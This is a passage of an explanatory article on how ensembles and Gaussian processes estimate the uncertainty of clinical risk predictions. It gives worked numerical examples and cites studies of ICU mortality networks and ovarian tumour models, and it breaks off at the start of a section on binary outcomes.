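# Ensemble and Gaussian process uncertainty estimates in clinical decision support, and why they often leave the output unchanged

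## What does it mean for a clinical model to be uncertain?

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer a particular event within a set time. Hospitals and general practices run these models inside clinical decision support systems, software that gives clinicians a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a specific patient. Most models return only the predicted risk, but some researchers also want a measure of how well the data on earlier patients support that prediction. One way to get this measure is to train a set of models separately, called an ensemble, and calculate how much their predictions disagree. Another is to use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose variance grows with a patient's distance from the training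 data.

### Risks, alerts and recommendations

In *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) distinguish systems built on hand-written if-then rules from those that use machine learning or statistical pattern recognition. A machine-learning system first computes a risk or a score, and what the clinician sees depends on how its designers present that result.

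Sometimes the clinician sees the risk itself. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows the output of CRASH, a web calculator for traumatic brain injury, for an imagined 54-year-old with a 59% estimated risk of death or severe disability at six months. Other systems turn the number into an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which its maker reported in use at 731 US hospitals in August 2025. The model computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for emergency and hospitalized patients. That score is not an absolute probability, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and the alert appears once the score passes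 a threshold that each health system chooses. A risk can also be used to make a recommendation. Under the UK guidelines described in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, clinicians calculated a patient's cardiovascular risk with the QRISK2 model and considered a statin if it was 10% or more.

### From logit to predicted risk

A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the recorded outcomes of past patients. For a yes-or-no outcome the chain ends in one number, the logit, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit z into a probability p:

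p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. A logit of 0 gives a risk of 50%, −0.85 gives 30%, and 4 gives 98%. The model calculates a logit, and therefore a risk, for every input, even a record with the age mistyped as 400. The formula doesn't account for how many similar patients were in the training data.

### Two patients at 30%

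A model can predict the same risk for two people while having much less evidence for one of them. Suppose a network predicts a 30% risk of some event for both. The first person resembles 5,000 patients in the training data, 1,500 of whom had the event. The second resembles only ten, three of whom had it. A real network doesn't store these counts, and may reach 30% for the second person by extrapolating from patients quite unlike him.

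Bayesian statistics quantifies the difference. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible answer is before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each answer is afterwards. If every risk from 0 to 100% is equally plausible under the prior, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from about 29% to 31% for the first patient and from about 11% to 61% for the second. For a third patient who resembles nobody in the data, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the range stays at 2.5% to 97.5%.

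In a neural network the prior and posterior usually cover the weights, since different weights define different functions from patient to risk. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them, each weighted by its posterior plausibility. With X for the new patient's data, D for the training data and W for the weights, the average is

p(y | X, D) = ∫ p(y | X, W) p(W | D) dW

and its result is the posterior predictive distribution of the outcome y. Networks have far too many weights for anyone to compute this integral exactly, so every practical method approximates it.

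Averaging can change the predicted risk as well as put a range around it. Riley and colleagues describe a man for whom a fitted model predicts a 5.1% risk of prostate cancer, while the mean of his uncertainty distribution is 4.7%. He would choose a biopsy at a risk of 5% or more, so using the mean changes the decision. Such reversals should be uncommon because they require both a risk close to the threshold and a skewed distribution.

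### Chance and ignorance

The 30% already expresses one sort of uncertainty. A doctor can tell a patient that 30 out of 100 people like her will die within five years, but neither of them knows whether she will be one of the 30. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from chance or noise in the outcome, so data on more patients like her would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the risk itself, and more relevant data would reduce it. The uncertainty about the first of the two patients above is almost entirely aleatoric, while the second has a good deal of both kinds.

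The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which predictors the model uses. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, point out that a predicted risk is the frequency of the event in a subgroup with the same predictor values, and that any person belongs to endlessly many subgroups. Adding a genetic test to the predictors changes the subgroup and therefore the risk. Part of what looked like chance was then due to a missing measurement. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it means that nobody has one true individual risk for a model to estimate. Uncertainty can therefore be called irreducible only for a given set of predictors.

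Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest for an out-of-distribution patient, meaning one unlike those the model learned from. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a program that locates organs on MRI scans and a patient with situs inversus, whose organs lie in mirror image. Most cases are harder to notice. A whole hospital can be out of distribution if its patients or equipment differ from those of the hospital that supplied the training data, a source of uncertainty included in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025). A patient's values can also be common individually but rare in combination, such as an age of 30 and advanced heart failure. Clinicians cannot be expected to spot these cases. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*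 (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do not know the training data in enough detail, which leaves them to distrust every prediction or trust too many.

### Measuring a model over a population

Developers evaluate models on groups of patients whose outcomes they know. The usual measures assess different strengths, and a model can have one strength but lack another.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk, and its standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines precision (the share of flagged patients who have the event) with recall (the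 share of patients with the event whom the model flags) across all possible thresholds. Many researchers prefer AUPRC when the event is rare. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object that it ignores patients the model correctly does not flag, changes with how common the event is, and has no clear interpretation. An AUPRC of 0.4 may be excellent for an event that affects 2% of patients, but it is worse than chance for one that affects half.

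A model can rank patients well even if its predicted risks are wrong. Dividing every risk by 100, for example, doesn't change the AUROC. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a risk of 30% should have the event. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference between ranking and calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than its predicted risks implied.

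Expected calibration error summarizes calibration in one number. The analyst groups patients by predicted risk, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 800 patients a risk of 10% and 96 of them (12%) have the event, while it gives another 200 a risk of 40% and 60 of them (30%) have it. The gaps are 2 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The result depends on how the analyst groups the patients, and errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out.

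Negative log-likelihood reflects both ranking and calibration. For each patient, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the event occurs, a prediction of 90% adds 0.11 to the total, one of 30% adds 1.20 and one of 1% adds 4.61, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Only the correct probabilities minimise it on average, which is why developers train networks on it.

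A network trained to minimise negative log-likelihood can still be overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large image and text classifiers of the time were more confident than they were accurate. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the negative log-likelihood further just by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant fitted on held-out data. The correction worked well on data like the training data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated when the data shifted.

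This kind of correction also cannot separate the two patients at 30%, because they have the same logit and get the same constant, so their new risks are the same.

### Well calibrated, and unfounded for one patient

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 1,000 patients. Of these, 990 are of a common type whose event rate is 30%, and 297 of them have the event. The other ten have a rare condition that hardly appeared in the training data, and eight of them have the event. The total is 305 events against a predicted 300, so the point on a calibration plot would be almost perfect even though the prediction for the ten patients was 50 percentage points too low.

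Only a much stricter standard, which Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, would expose the error. It requires predicted and observed risks to agree for every combination of predictor values. They consider this unachievable in practice because most combinations have too few patients to check. They also link strong calibration to epistemic uncertainty.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much the predicted risk for a single patient can differ between models that perform similarly well overall. They trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and tested them on 100 real patients whose data they had set aside. The models came from 594 scenarios, each run on 100 random training samples. The scenarios varied the algorithm, the handling of variables and missing data, the definition of tumour size and the hospital that supplied the data. For each test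 patient, the team calculated the range that covered the middle 95% of predicted risks. When only the training sample varied, this range averaged 22 percentage points for models trained on 400 patients and 4 points for models trained on 10,000. When the scenario varied too, the range still averaged 39 points with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it reached 99. Average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout.

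Some of that spread is less alarming than it sounds, because the larger training sets were synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients, and a hospital in Leuven would not normally choose a model trained only in Malmö. But the team never varied the six predictors, which probably made the spread too small. Barreñada and colleagues also count the choices of how to measure a tumour and whose patients to learn from, which a more flexible neural network cannot settle. Blattmann and colleagues make the common assumption that uncertainty about the form of the model is negligible once a network is flexible enough to represent almost any function. That may be fair for the form of the function, but not for these other choices.

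A calibrated model can still be useful despite this, as Barreñada and colleagues say. If decisions based on a model lead to better outcomes on average, that is sufficient reason to use it, even when another model with the same average benefit would select different people for treatment. But a clinician can't tell from the average benefit which predictions rest on little evidence.

### The case for saying "I don't know"

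Kompa, Snoek and Beam made the best-known argument that medical models should report their own uncertainty. Doctors faced with an unusual case ask a colleague, and Kompa and colleagues wanted software to have an equivalent. A model would estimate its uncertainty for each patient and could withhold a prediction when that uncertainty was high, so that a person would look again or order more tests. They noted that four of the most cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way of doing this.

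Their illustration uses a public dataset on heart disease. They drew 1,000 new datasets from it by bootstrapping, which means sampling patients at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They fitted a logistic regression to each (a simple model that passes one weighted sum through the sigmoid) and collected the 1,000 risks that two patients received. Patient 1 had a risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. Patient 2 had a risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3. If the spreads are roughly bell-shaped, 95% of the models put patient 1 between about 40% and 70%, and patient 2 between about 35% and 95%. The authors would flag patient 2 for more information before any decision. (One sentence in the article swaps the two patients, but the figures, the caption and the conclusion agree.)

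The example also shows why the predicted risk cannot replace the missing number. Patient 2's estimate moves twice as much as patient 1's when the data change, yet patient 1 would rank as more uncertain by predicted risk alone, because that risk is closer to 50%.

Riley and colleagues, who support Kompa's position, think models should quantify uncertainty as a rule, but they leave open whether a given patient should hear about it. Some people object to showing clinicians and patients such ranges, they note, because a 30% risk is hard enough to explain without one, and because the range may cause anxiety or reduce trust in the doctor. Their position seems right, since the range is useful well before any conversation with a patient. In one of their examples, a model built on 500 heart-attack patients gave someone a 24% risk of dying within 30 days, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A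 hospital would want to know the interval was that wide before installing the model.

The bootstrap can understate uncertainty for out-of-distribution patients. All 1,000 of Kompa's models were logistic regressions fitted to resampled copies of one dataset, so they differ only because of the resampling. For a patient unlike anyone in that dataset, they may all extrapolate in the same direction and agree closely on a risk that no data support. Kompa and colleagues expect a good uncertainty measure to rise as a patient gets further from the training data. For neural networks, the closest method to the bootstrap is the ensemble, and whether its members disagree more about such patients depends on how they come to differ.

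## How does an ensemble estimate uncertainty?

Training a neural network is partly random, so two runs on the same patient data produce different networks. Both may fit the data equally well and still predict different risks for the same person. An ensemble uses these differences in prediction to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### The algorithm

Engineers had long combined neural networks to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using the same technique to estimate uncertainty, as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks. The method has five steps when applied to a clinical risk.

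1. Choose a network design and a loss function for training to minimise, such as negative log-likelihood.
2. Set the network's weights to random numbers and train it on the whole training set, in random order.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are M networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5.
4. For a new patient, calculate the risk p_m from each network m and average them: p̄ = (1/M) Σ p_m.
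5. Measure how far the M risks spread around their average.

The original method optionally includes adversarial training, in which each network also learns from copies of the training examples that are slightly altered to increase the loss as fast as possible. This makes the predictions change more smoothly between similar inputs.

Step 4 averages probabilities, and averaging logits would give a different result. If five networks predict 5%, 10%, 30%, 45% and 60%, the mean probability is 30%, but the mean logit corresponds to a risk of 24%. A system with a decision threshold of 25% would therefore alert only if it averaged probabilities.

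### Why the networks differ

Logistic regression normally has a single best fit to a dataset, and a sound fitting procedure finds it from any starting point, so Kompa and colleagues had to resample their patients to get 1,000 different models. A neural network's loss has many low points that are about equally good, and small random differences between training runs determine which one each run reaches.

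*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) lists several sources of randomness in training. The initial weights are random, and training processes patients in small random batches, so their order varies. Some designs also add noise on purpose. The hardware contributes too, because parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. A random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, controls most of this. In *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, for example, changing the seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the batches.

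Developers can add variety by giving the networks different designs. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble of 33 transformers, a type of network best known from language models. The researchers kept the best of a larger number they had already trained while searching for good settings, which avoided most of the extra computation. Disagreement in such an ensemble also reflects uncertainty about which settings to use.

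Each network can also be trained on a different resample of the patients, as in the bootstrap. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues advise against this for neural networks. A bootstrap sample contains on average only 63% of the distinct patients in the original data, and in their experiments losing that data worsened predictions. Random starts and random ordering made the networks varied enough to give good results on their benchmarks.

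The networks in an ensemble may not disagree where they should, even if the ensemble does well on benchmarks. Blattmann and colleagues point out that nothing in independent training pushes the networks towards different functions, so they may learn nearly the same one and make similar predictions even for an out-of-distribution patient.

### Two patients, five networks

Suppose five networks predict risks of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 for patient A, and 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 for patient B. The average prediction is 0.30 for both patients.

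The plainest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the five risks, which is 1.4 percentage points for A and 20.7 for B. Clinical studies also use two others. One is the variance of the logits. With z_m for the logit from network m and z̄ for the average logit, it is

Var(z) = (1/M) Σ (z_m − z̄)²

Blattmann and colleagues convert the variance into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − e^(−k·Var(z)), where k is a constant they choose. The score is easier to plot than the variance and leaves the order of the patients unchanged.

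The other measure comes from information theory and starts from entropy. The entropy of a predicted risk p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and equals the average negative log-likelihood of the prediction if p is correct. A prediction of 30% scores 1.20 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, so its entropy is 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.61. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero for a risk of 0 or 100% and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at 50%.

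For an ensemble, the entropy of the average risk splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + MI

The first part is the mean entropy of the members, which researchers read as aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, MI, is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which they read as epistemic uncertainty. As *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains, it measures how much the uncertainty about the outcome would fall if we knew which weights were correct. If all the networks agree, knowing the right one would not change the prediction, so the mutual information is zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the formal version of this decomposition to Depeweg and colleagues and its popularity to Smith and Gal, both in 2018.

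| Measure | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of the risks | 0.014 | 0.207 |
| Variance of the logits | 0.0045 | 1.55 |
| Entropy of the average risk (nats) | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Mean entropy of the members (nats) | 0.610 | 0.499 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0005 | 0.11 |

The entropy of the average is the same for both patients because it depends only on the average. For A, nearly all of it is aleatoric. For B, 0.11 of the 0.61 nats is epistemic. The epistemic share is small even though the five predictions run from 5% to 60%, because most of those predictions are themselves uncertain about the outcome. Learning which network was right would therefore still leave much of the uncertainty.

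The variance of the logits and the mutual information can rank patients quite differently when risks are close to 0 or 100%, because large differences between logits there become tiny differences between probabilities. Suppose a patient C gets risks of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The highest is 20 times the lowest, and the variance of the logits is 1.17, about three quarters of B's. But the mutual information is only 0.003 nats, less than a thirtieth of B's.

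Blattmann and colleagues prefer logits because they want a measure that doesn't depend on the average risk. They object that entropy and mutual information peak at 50% and describe uncertainty about the outcome instead of the prediction. The objection holds for entropy but is too strong for mutual information, which is zero if all five networks predict exactly 50%. For a clinician who would treat at a risk of 10%, the networks' disagreement about patient C makes no difference, and a measure that stays low for this patient is convenient. Someone who wants to know how well the training data cover similar patients would learn more from the spread of the logits, provided it reflects the amount of evidence.

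Both readings assume that the M networks are equally plausible draws from a posterior distribution over the weights, which the training procedure does not guarantee. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, which makes sense only if the weights have a probability distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not present their method as Bayesian. They saw an ensemble as a way to combine several models into a stronger one, whereas Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and averages over them only because the data have not yet identified which.

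For a continuous outcome, such as days in hospital, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed on a small artificial dataset that the spread of the means alone is a poor estimate of the total variance, because it omits the noise in the outcome.

### Two hundred networks for the same patients

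*Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem to the attention of many medical researchers. The team predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, using recurrent neural networks that processed each record in time order, in one-day blocks. Their main dataset was MIMIC-III, the records of 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 9,974 died during their stay. After searching for the best settings, the team trained 200 copies of the network that differed only in their random seed.

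The 200 networks performed almost equally well on the measures that developers normally report, so a hospital would have had little basis for choosing among them. On the test patients, their average AUROC was 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) and their average AUPRC was 0.389 (standard deviation 0.006). They were also well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.016.

For some patients, the predicted risk of death varied by as much as 57.5 percentage points across the 200 networks, depending on the seed. A range across five networks is bound to be narrower. Nobody could have identified these patients from their average risk, because patients with similar averages had quite different standard deviations. Predictions varied less, on average, for patients who survived than for those who died.

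Dusenberry and colleagues then gave each network its own decision threshold, set to catch 70% of the patients who died with as few false alarms as possible, and used it to make a yes-or-no prediction for every patient. The networks' predictions agreed for one patient shown in the paper and were deeply split for another. Some of that disagreement may come from the thresholds, which also varied between networks. But a hospital that retrained its model would normally reset the threshold too, so both changes could affect the patient's prediction.

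The networks' disagreement rose with age, as mortality did, and was slightly higher for women. Networks that predicted better for men tended to predict worse for women (the correlation between the two AUPRCs was −0.44), so an arbitrary choice of seed could improve predictions for one sex while worsening them for the other.

Averaging the 200 networks raised the AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.864 and lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.209 to 0.205. Some improvement in the negative log-likelihood is guaranteed when the networks disagree, because the curve of the logarithm gives the average risk a lower value than the networks have on average. If patient B has the event, for example, the average risk of 30% scores 1.20, while the five separate risks score 1.56 on average. Dusenberry and colleagues warned that the average hides the disagreement, and that a physician who sees only the average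 cannot tell which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

### What later studies found

Later work confirmed the basic result with other data and other types of network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on networks that predict whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. When the researchers altered the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in the records, some predictions switched between "at risk" and "not at risk". In two networks that differed only in their random seed, the predictions that switched were for largely different patients.

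Lopez-Martinez and colleagues studied the consequences for a care manager who can contact only a limited number of people each month. They trained ten networks with different random seeds on the records of about 1.6 million Stanford patients to predict emergency admissions within 30 days. The networks had nearly the same AUROC but ranked the patients differently. Two networks put a random pair of patients in opposite orders about 3% of the time. For diabetes admissions, with only 701 cases to learn from, this happened about 21% of the time, compared with about 5% for logistic regression.

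They also tested averaging as a remedy. For emergency admissions, ensembles of ten networks ordered only about 1% of pairs differently, which made them more stable than logistic regression. In the contact list of the 30 patients at highest risk, the share of each gender varied by 10 percentage points between single networks and by 5 between ensembles. Averaging therefore makes the predicted risk less arbitrary, but it adds no information about patients missing from the training data, so the average can be stable and still consistently wrong for them.

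Retraining a model with different seeds can miss much of the uncertainty in its predictions. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) simulated patients with known true risks and retrained each model 100 times, either with new seeds on the same 500 patients or on a fresh sample of 500 each time. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 11 percentage points for a small network and 14 for a larger one when only the seed changed. With fresh samples, those ranges widened to 39 and 49 points.

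In these figures the seed accounts for little more than a quarter of the width, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable in size. An ensemble trained on one fixed dataset would therefore have missed most of the uncertainty that comes from who happened to be in that dataset. Resampling would capture more of it, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy. The simulation had only five predictors, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere, but the result is a reason to treat the spread of an ordinary ensemble as a lower estimate of the uncertainty.

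Miller and Blume also measured how often retraining changes a decision, using the proportion of pairs of models that lead to different decisions for a patient. At a threshold of 20%, the five networks above all lead to the same decision for patient A. For patient B, two predictions fall below the threshold and three above it, so six of the ten pairs lead to different decisions. Miller and Blume applied the measure to GUSTO-I, a trial in which 7% of heart-attack patients died within 30 days, with a decision threshold of about 7%. The networks' predictions varied most for patients at high risk, but much of that variation had no effect on the decision because it occurred well above the threshold.

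### Cost, and two cheaper methods

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, both to train and to run, and five times the storage. The networks can run in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow. For small networks and tables of patient data, the extra computation is modest. It grows quickly when researchers use many networks to measure disagreement in detail. Dusenberry and colleagues used 200 networks with 6.16 million weights each, or about 1.2 billion in total. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues tested ensembles on only one of their four prediction tasks because training a hundred networks took so much computation.

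Small ensembles save money but give only a rough estimate of how much the predictions spread. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from five networks is typically off by about a third, and one from 200 networks by about 5%. With five networks, a system that flags every patient above a certain spread would flag some largely by chance. Adding networks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the networks differ more from each other.

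Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of risk estimates from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running each patient's data through the network several times. Each run uses a different selection of units and gives a slightly different risk, and the same formulas then apply. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the result as an ensemble whose members share their weights, but in their tests separate networks did as well or better. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cautions that dropout may be less well calibrated than an ensemble and may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty properly. Lechuga López and colleagues say dropout remains popular in medicine because it is simple.

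A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight, usually a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. To predict, the software draws a complete set of weights from these distributions, calculates the risk, and repeats this as often as the user likes. Training minimises

KL(q(W) ‖ p(W)) − E_q[ln p(Y | X, W)]

where q(W) is the learned distribution of the weights, p(W) is the prior, and X and Y are the training patients and their outcomes. The second term rewards a good fit to the outcomes. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Most versions also treat the weights as independent of each other, which researchers call the mean-field approximation. Blattmann and colleagues describe the balance between the two terms as delicate: too much emphasis on the prior gives a poor fit, and too little gives overconfident predictions.

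Dusenberry and colleagues found a version that needed less computation and worked well on their task. They used distributions only for the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents each drug, test or word in the record. This network had 7.22 million parameters. Its AUPRC was 0.398, against 0.392 for the average of the 200 separate networks. Its spread looked similar for the four patients they plotted, but four patients are too few to establish that the methods agree in general. The embeddings also suggested that rare words contributed to the uncertainty. The word "and", which occurred 42,812 times in the training notes, had one of the narrowest distributions, and "parvus", which occurred 132 times, had one of the widest.

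## How does a Gaussian process estimate uncertainty?

A Gaussian process explicitly assumes that one patient's outcome is evidence about another's only to the extent that the two patients are similar. Its variance therefore grows with distance from the training data. The networks in an ensemble may not disagree about an unfamiliar patient, because nothing in their training makes them. A Gaussian process's variance can be calculated exactly for continuous outcomes in small datasets, but large hospital datasets require approximations, some of which weaken the link between distance and variance.

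### A distribution over functions

A clinical model is a function f that turns a patient's data x into a number, such as days in hospital or a logit. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the functions that might be correct. By definition, the values f(x) for any finite list of patients have a joint normal distribution. Means and covariances fully determine this distribution, so a developer only has to specify a mean function and a kernel, which gives the covariances.

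The mean function m(x) is the value expected for a patient before any data arrive, and is often zero. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values for patients x and x′. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two patients' data, and a² is the prior variance of f. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the covariance falls with distance. If a and ℓ are both 1, the covariance is 0.61 for two patients one unit apart and 0.01 for two patients three units apart.

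### What one observation changes

Suppose we know the outcomes y of N patients, and each outcome equals f(x) plus normal noise with variance s². For a new patient x*, the posterior distribution of f(x*) is normal, with

mean = m(x*) + k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

The vector k* lists the kernel values between the new patient and each of the N earlier ones. K is the N × N table of kernel values among the earlier patients, I is the identity matrix, and m without an argument lists the earlier patients' prior means. The predicted mean is the new patient's prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the earlier patients' outcomes and their prior means. Patients similar to the new one get more weight. The inverse matrix adjusts the weights for noise and for overlap, since two nearly identical patients provide less information than two different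 ones. The predicted variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data.

With one noise-free observation, the matrices become single numbers. Suppose the prior mean is 0, a and ℓ are both 1, and the observed patient, at x = 0, has an outcome of 3. The kernel value between this patient and a new one at x is e^(−x²/2), so the posterior mean is 3e^(−x²/2) and the posterior variance is 1 − e^(−x²).

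| New patient at | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Middle 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 only |
| x = 1 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 3.38 |
| x = 2 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.98 | −1.54 to 2.35 |
| x = 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 | −1.93 to 1.99 |

At x = 1, the observation moves the prediction well away from zero and reduces the variance by about a third. At x = 3, the prediction is almost the same as it would be with no data.

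The outcomes y don't appear in the formula for the variance, so the variances in the table would be the same if the patient at x = 0 had an outcome of 300. Adding patients at one value of x also does little to reduce the variance at distant values. Ten patients at x = 0, each measured with a noise variance of 1, reduce the variance there to 0.09 but leave it at 1.00 for x = 3.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises steadily with distance from the training data. Their classic example is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel.

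The length scale ℓ determines how quickly uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. If ℓ were 3 instead of 1, the patient at x = 3 would have a variance of 0.63, which would indicate that this patient is fairly similar to the training patients. Developers usually fit ℓ to the training data, which by definition contain no out-of-distribution patients. Uncertainty is therefore guaranteed to rise with distance, but it may rise too slowly or too quickly for those patients.

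### Mean reversion

In the example, both the mean and the variance return to their prior values as the new patient moves away. Blattmann and colleagues derive this mean reversion for Gaussian processes in general. Write f* for the new patient's value and f₁ to f_N for the earlier patients' values. By Bayes' rule, their joint posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of each outcome:

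p(f*, f₁, …, f_N | D) ∝ p(f*, f₁, …, f_N) × p(y₁ | f₁) × … × p(y_N | f_N)

Now choose a radius beyond which the kernel is practically zero, and suppose that no training patient lies within it. Every f_i then has zero covariance with f*. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the prior splits into p(f*) × p(f₁, …, f_N). The likelihoods involve only the second factor. Averaging over f₁ to f_N turns everything except p(f*) into a constant, which leaves

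p(f* | D) = p(f*) = N(m(x*), k(x*, x*))

The new patient's posterior is therefore a normal distribution with the prior mean and the prior variance.

The derivation assumes that the outcomes are independent once f is known, which fails if patients on the same ward infect each other. It also assumes that the kernel falls towards zero with distance. An RBF kernel does this without ever reaching zero, so predictions return to the prior gradually as patients get further from the training data. Linear regression with a normal prior on its slopes is also a Gaussian process, but its kernel can grow without limit, so its predictions follow the fitted line however far the patient is from the training data.

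Blattmann and colleagues add that predictions also revert to the prior when nearby outcomes are pure noise and don't depend on f at all. The algebra is the same, but this case hardly applies to yes-or-no outcomes. If 2,500 of 5,000 similar patients die, the data establish a risk close to 50%. The uncertainty about that risk is small, even if each death is unpredictable, so there is no reason for the prediction to revert to a prior of, say, 7%.

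They also extend the argument to ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and dropout, because all of these have theoretical links to Gaussian processes under certain conditions. They acknowledge that training may not preserve the behaviour, and in their test on artificial data only the SNGP clearly reverted.

For a patient unlike those in the training data, the prediction reverts to the value of the mean function, which the developer chooses. If the model predicts a logit, a mean of zero corresponds to a risk of 50%. A developer could instead use the death rate in the data. In the trial data that Blattmann and colleagues used, 7% of the men with prostate cancer died of it within 13 years, which corresponds to a logit of −2.59.

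Liu and colleagues argue that a model should give every outcome equal probability when an input is unfamiliar, which means 50% for a yes-or-no outcome. They show that this choice minimises the expected loss in the worst case, where the truth about unfamiliar inputs is as unfavourable to the model as possible. They describe the choice as conservative, but for a rare outcome it seems too conservative to report as a risk, because 50% would put every unfamiliar patient above most decision thresholds. The event rate in the training data is a more natural default, although it would put many of these patients below the threshold without evidence that they belong there.

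### Yes-or-no outcomes

A death or a diagnosis is recorded as 0 or 1, so it can't equal f(x) plus normal noise. The usual solution is to let f(x) be the logit and apply the sigmoid function to get a risk. Multiplying a normal prior by sigmoid likelihoods gives a posterior that isn't normal, and its mean and variance have no exact formula.

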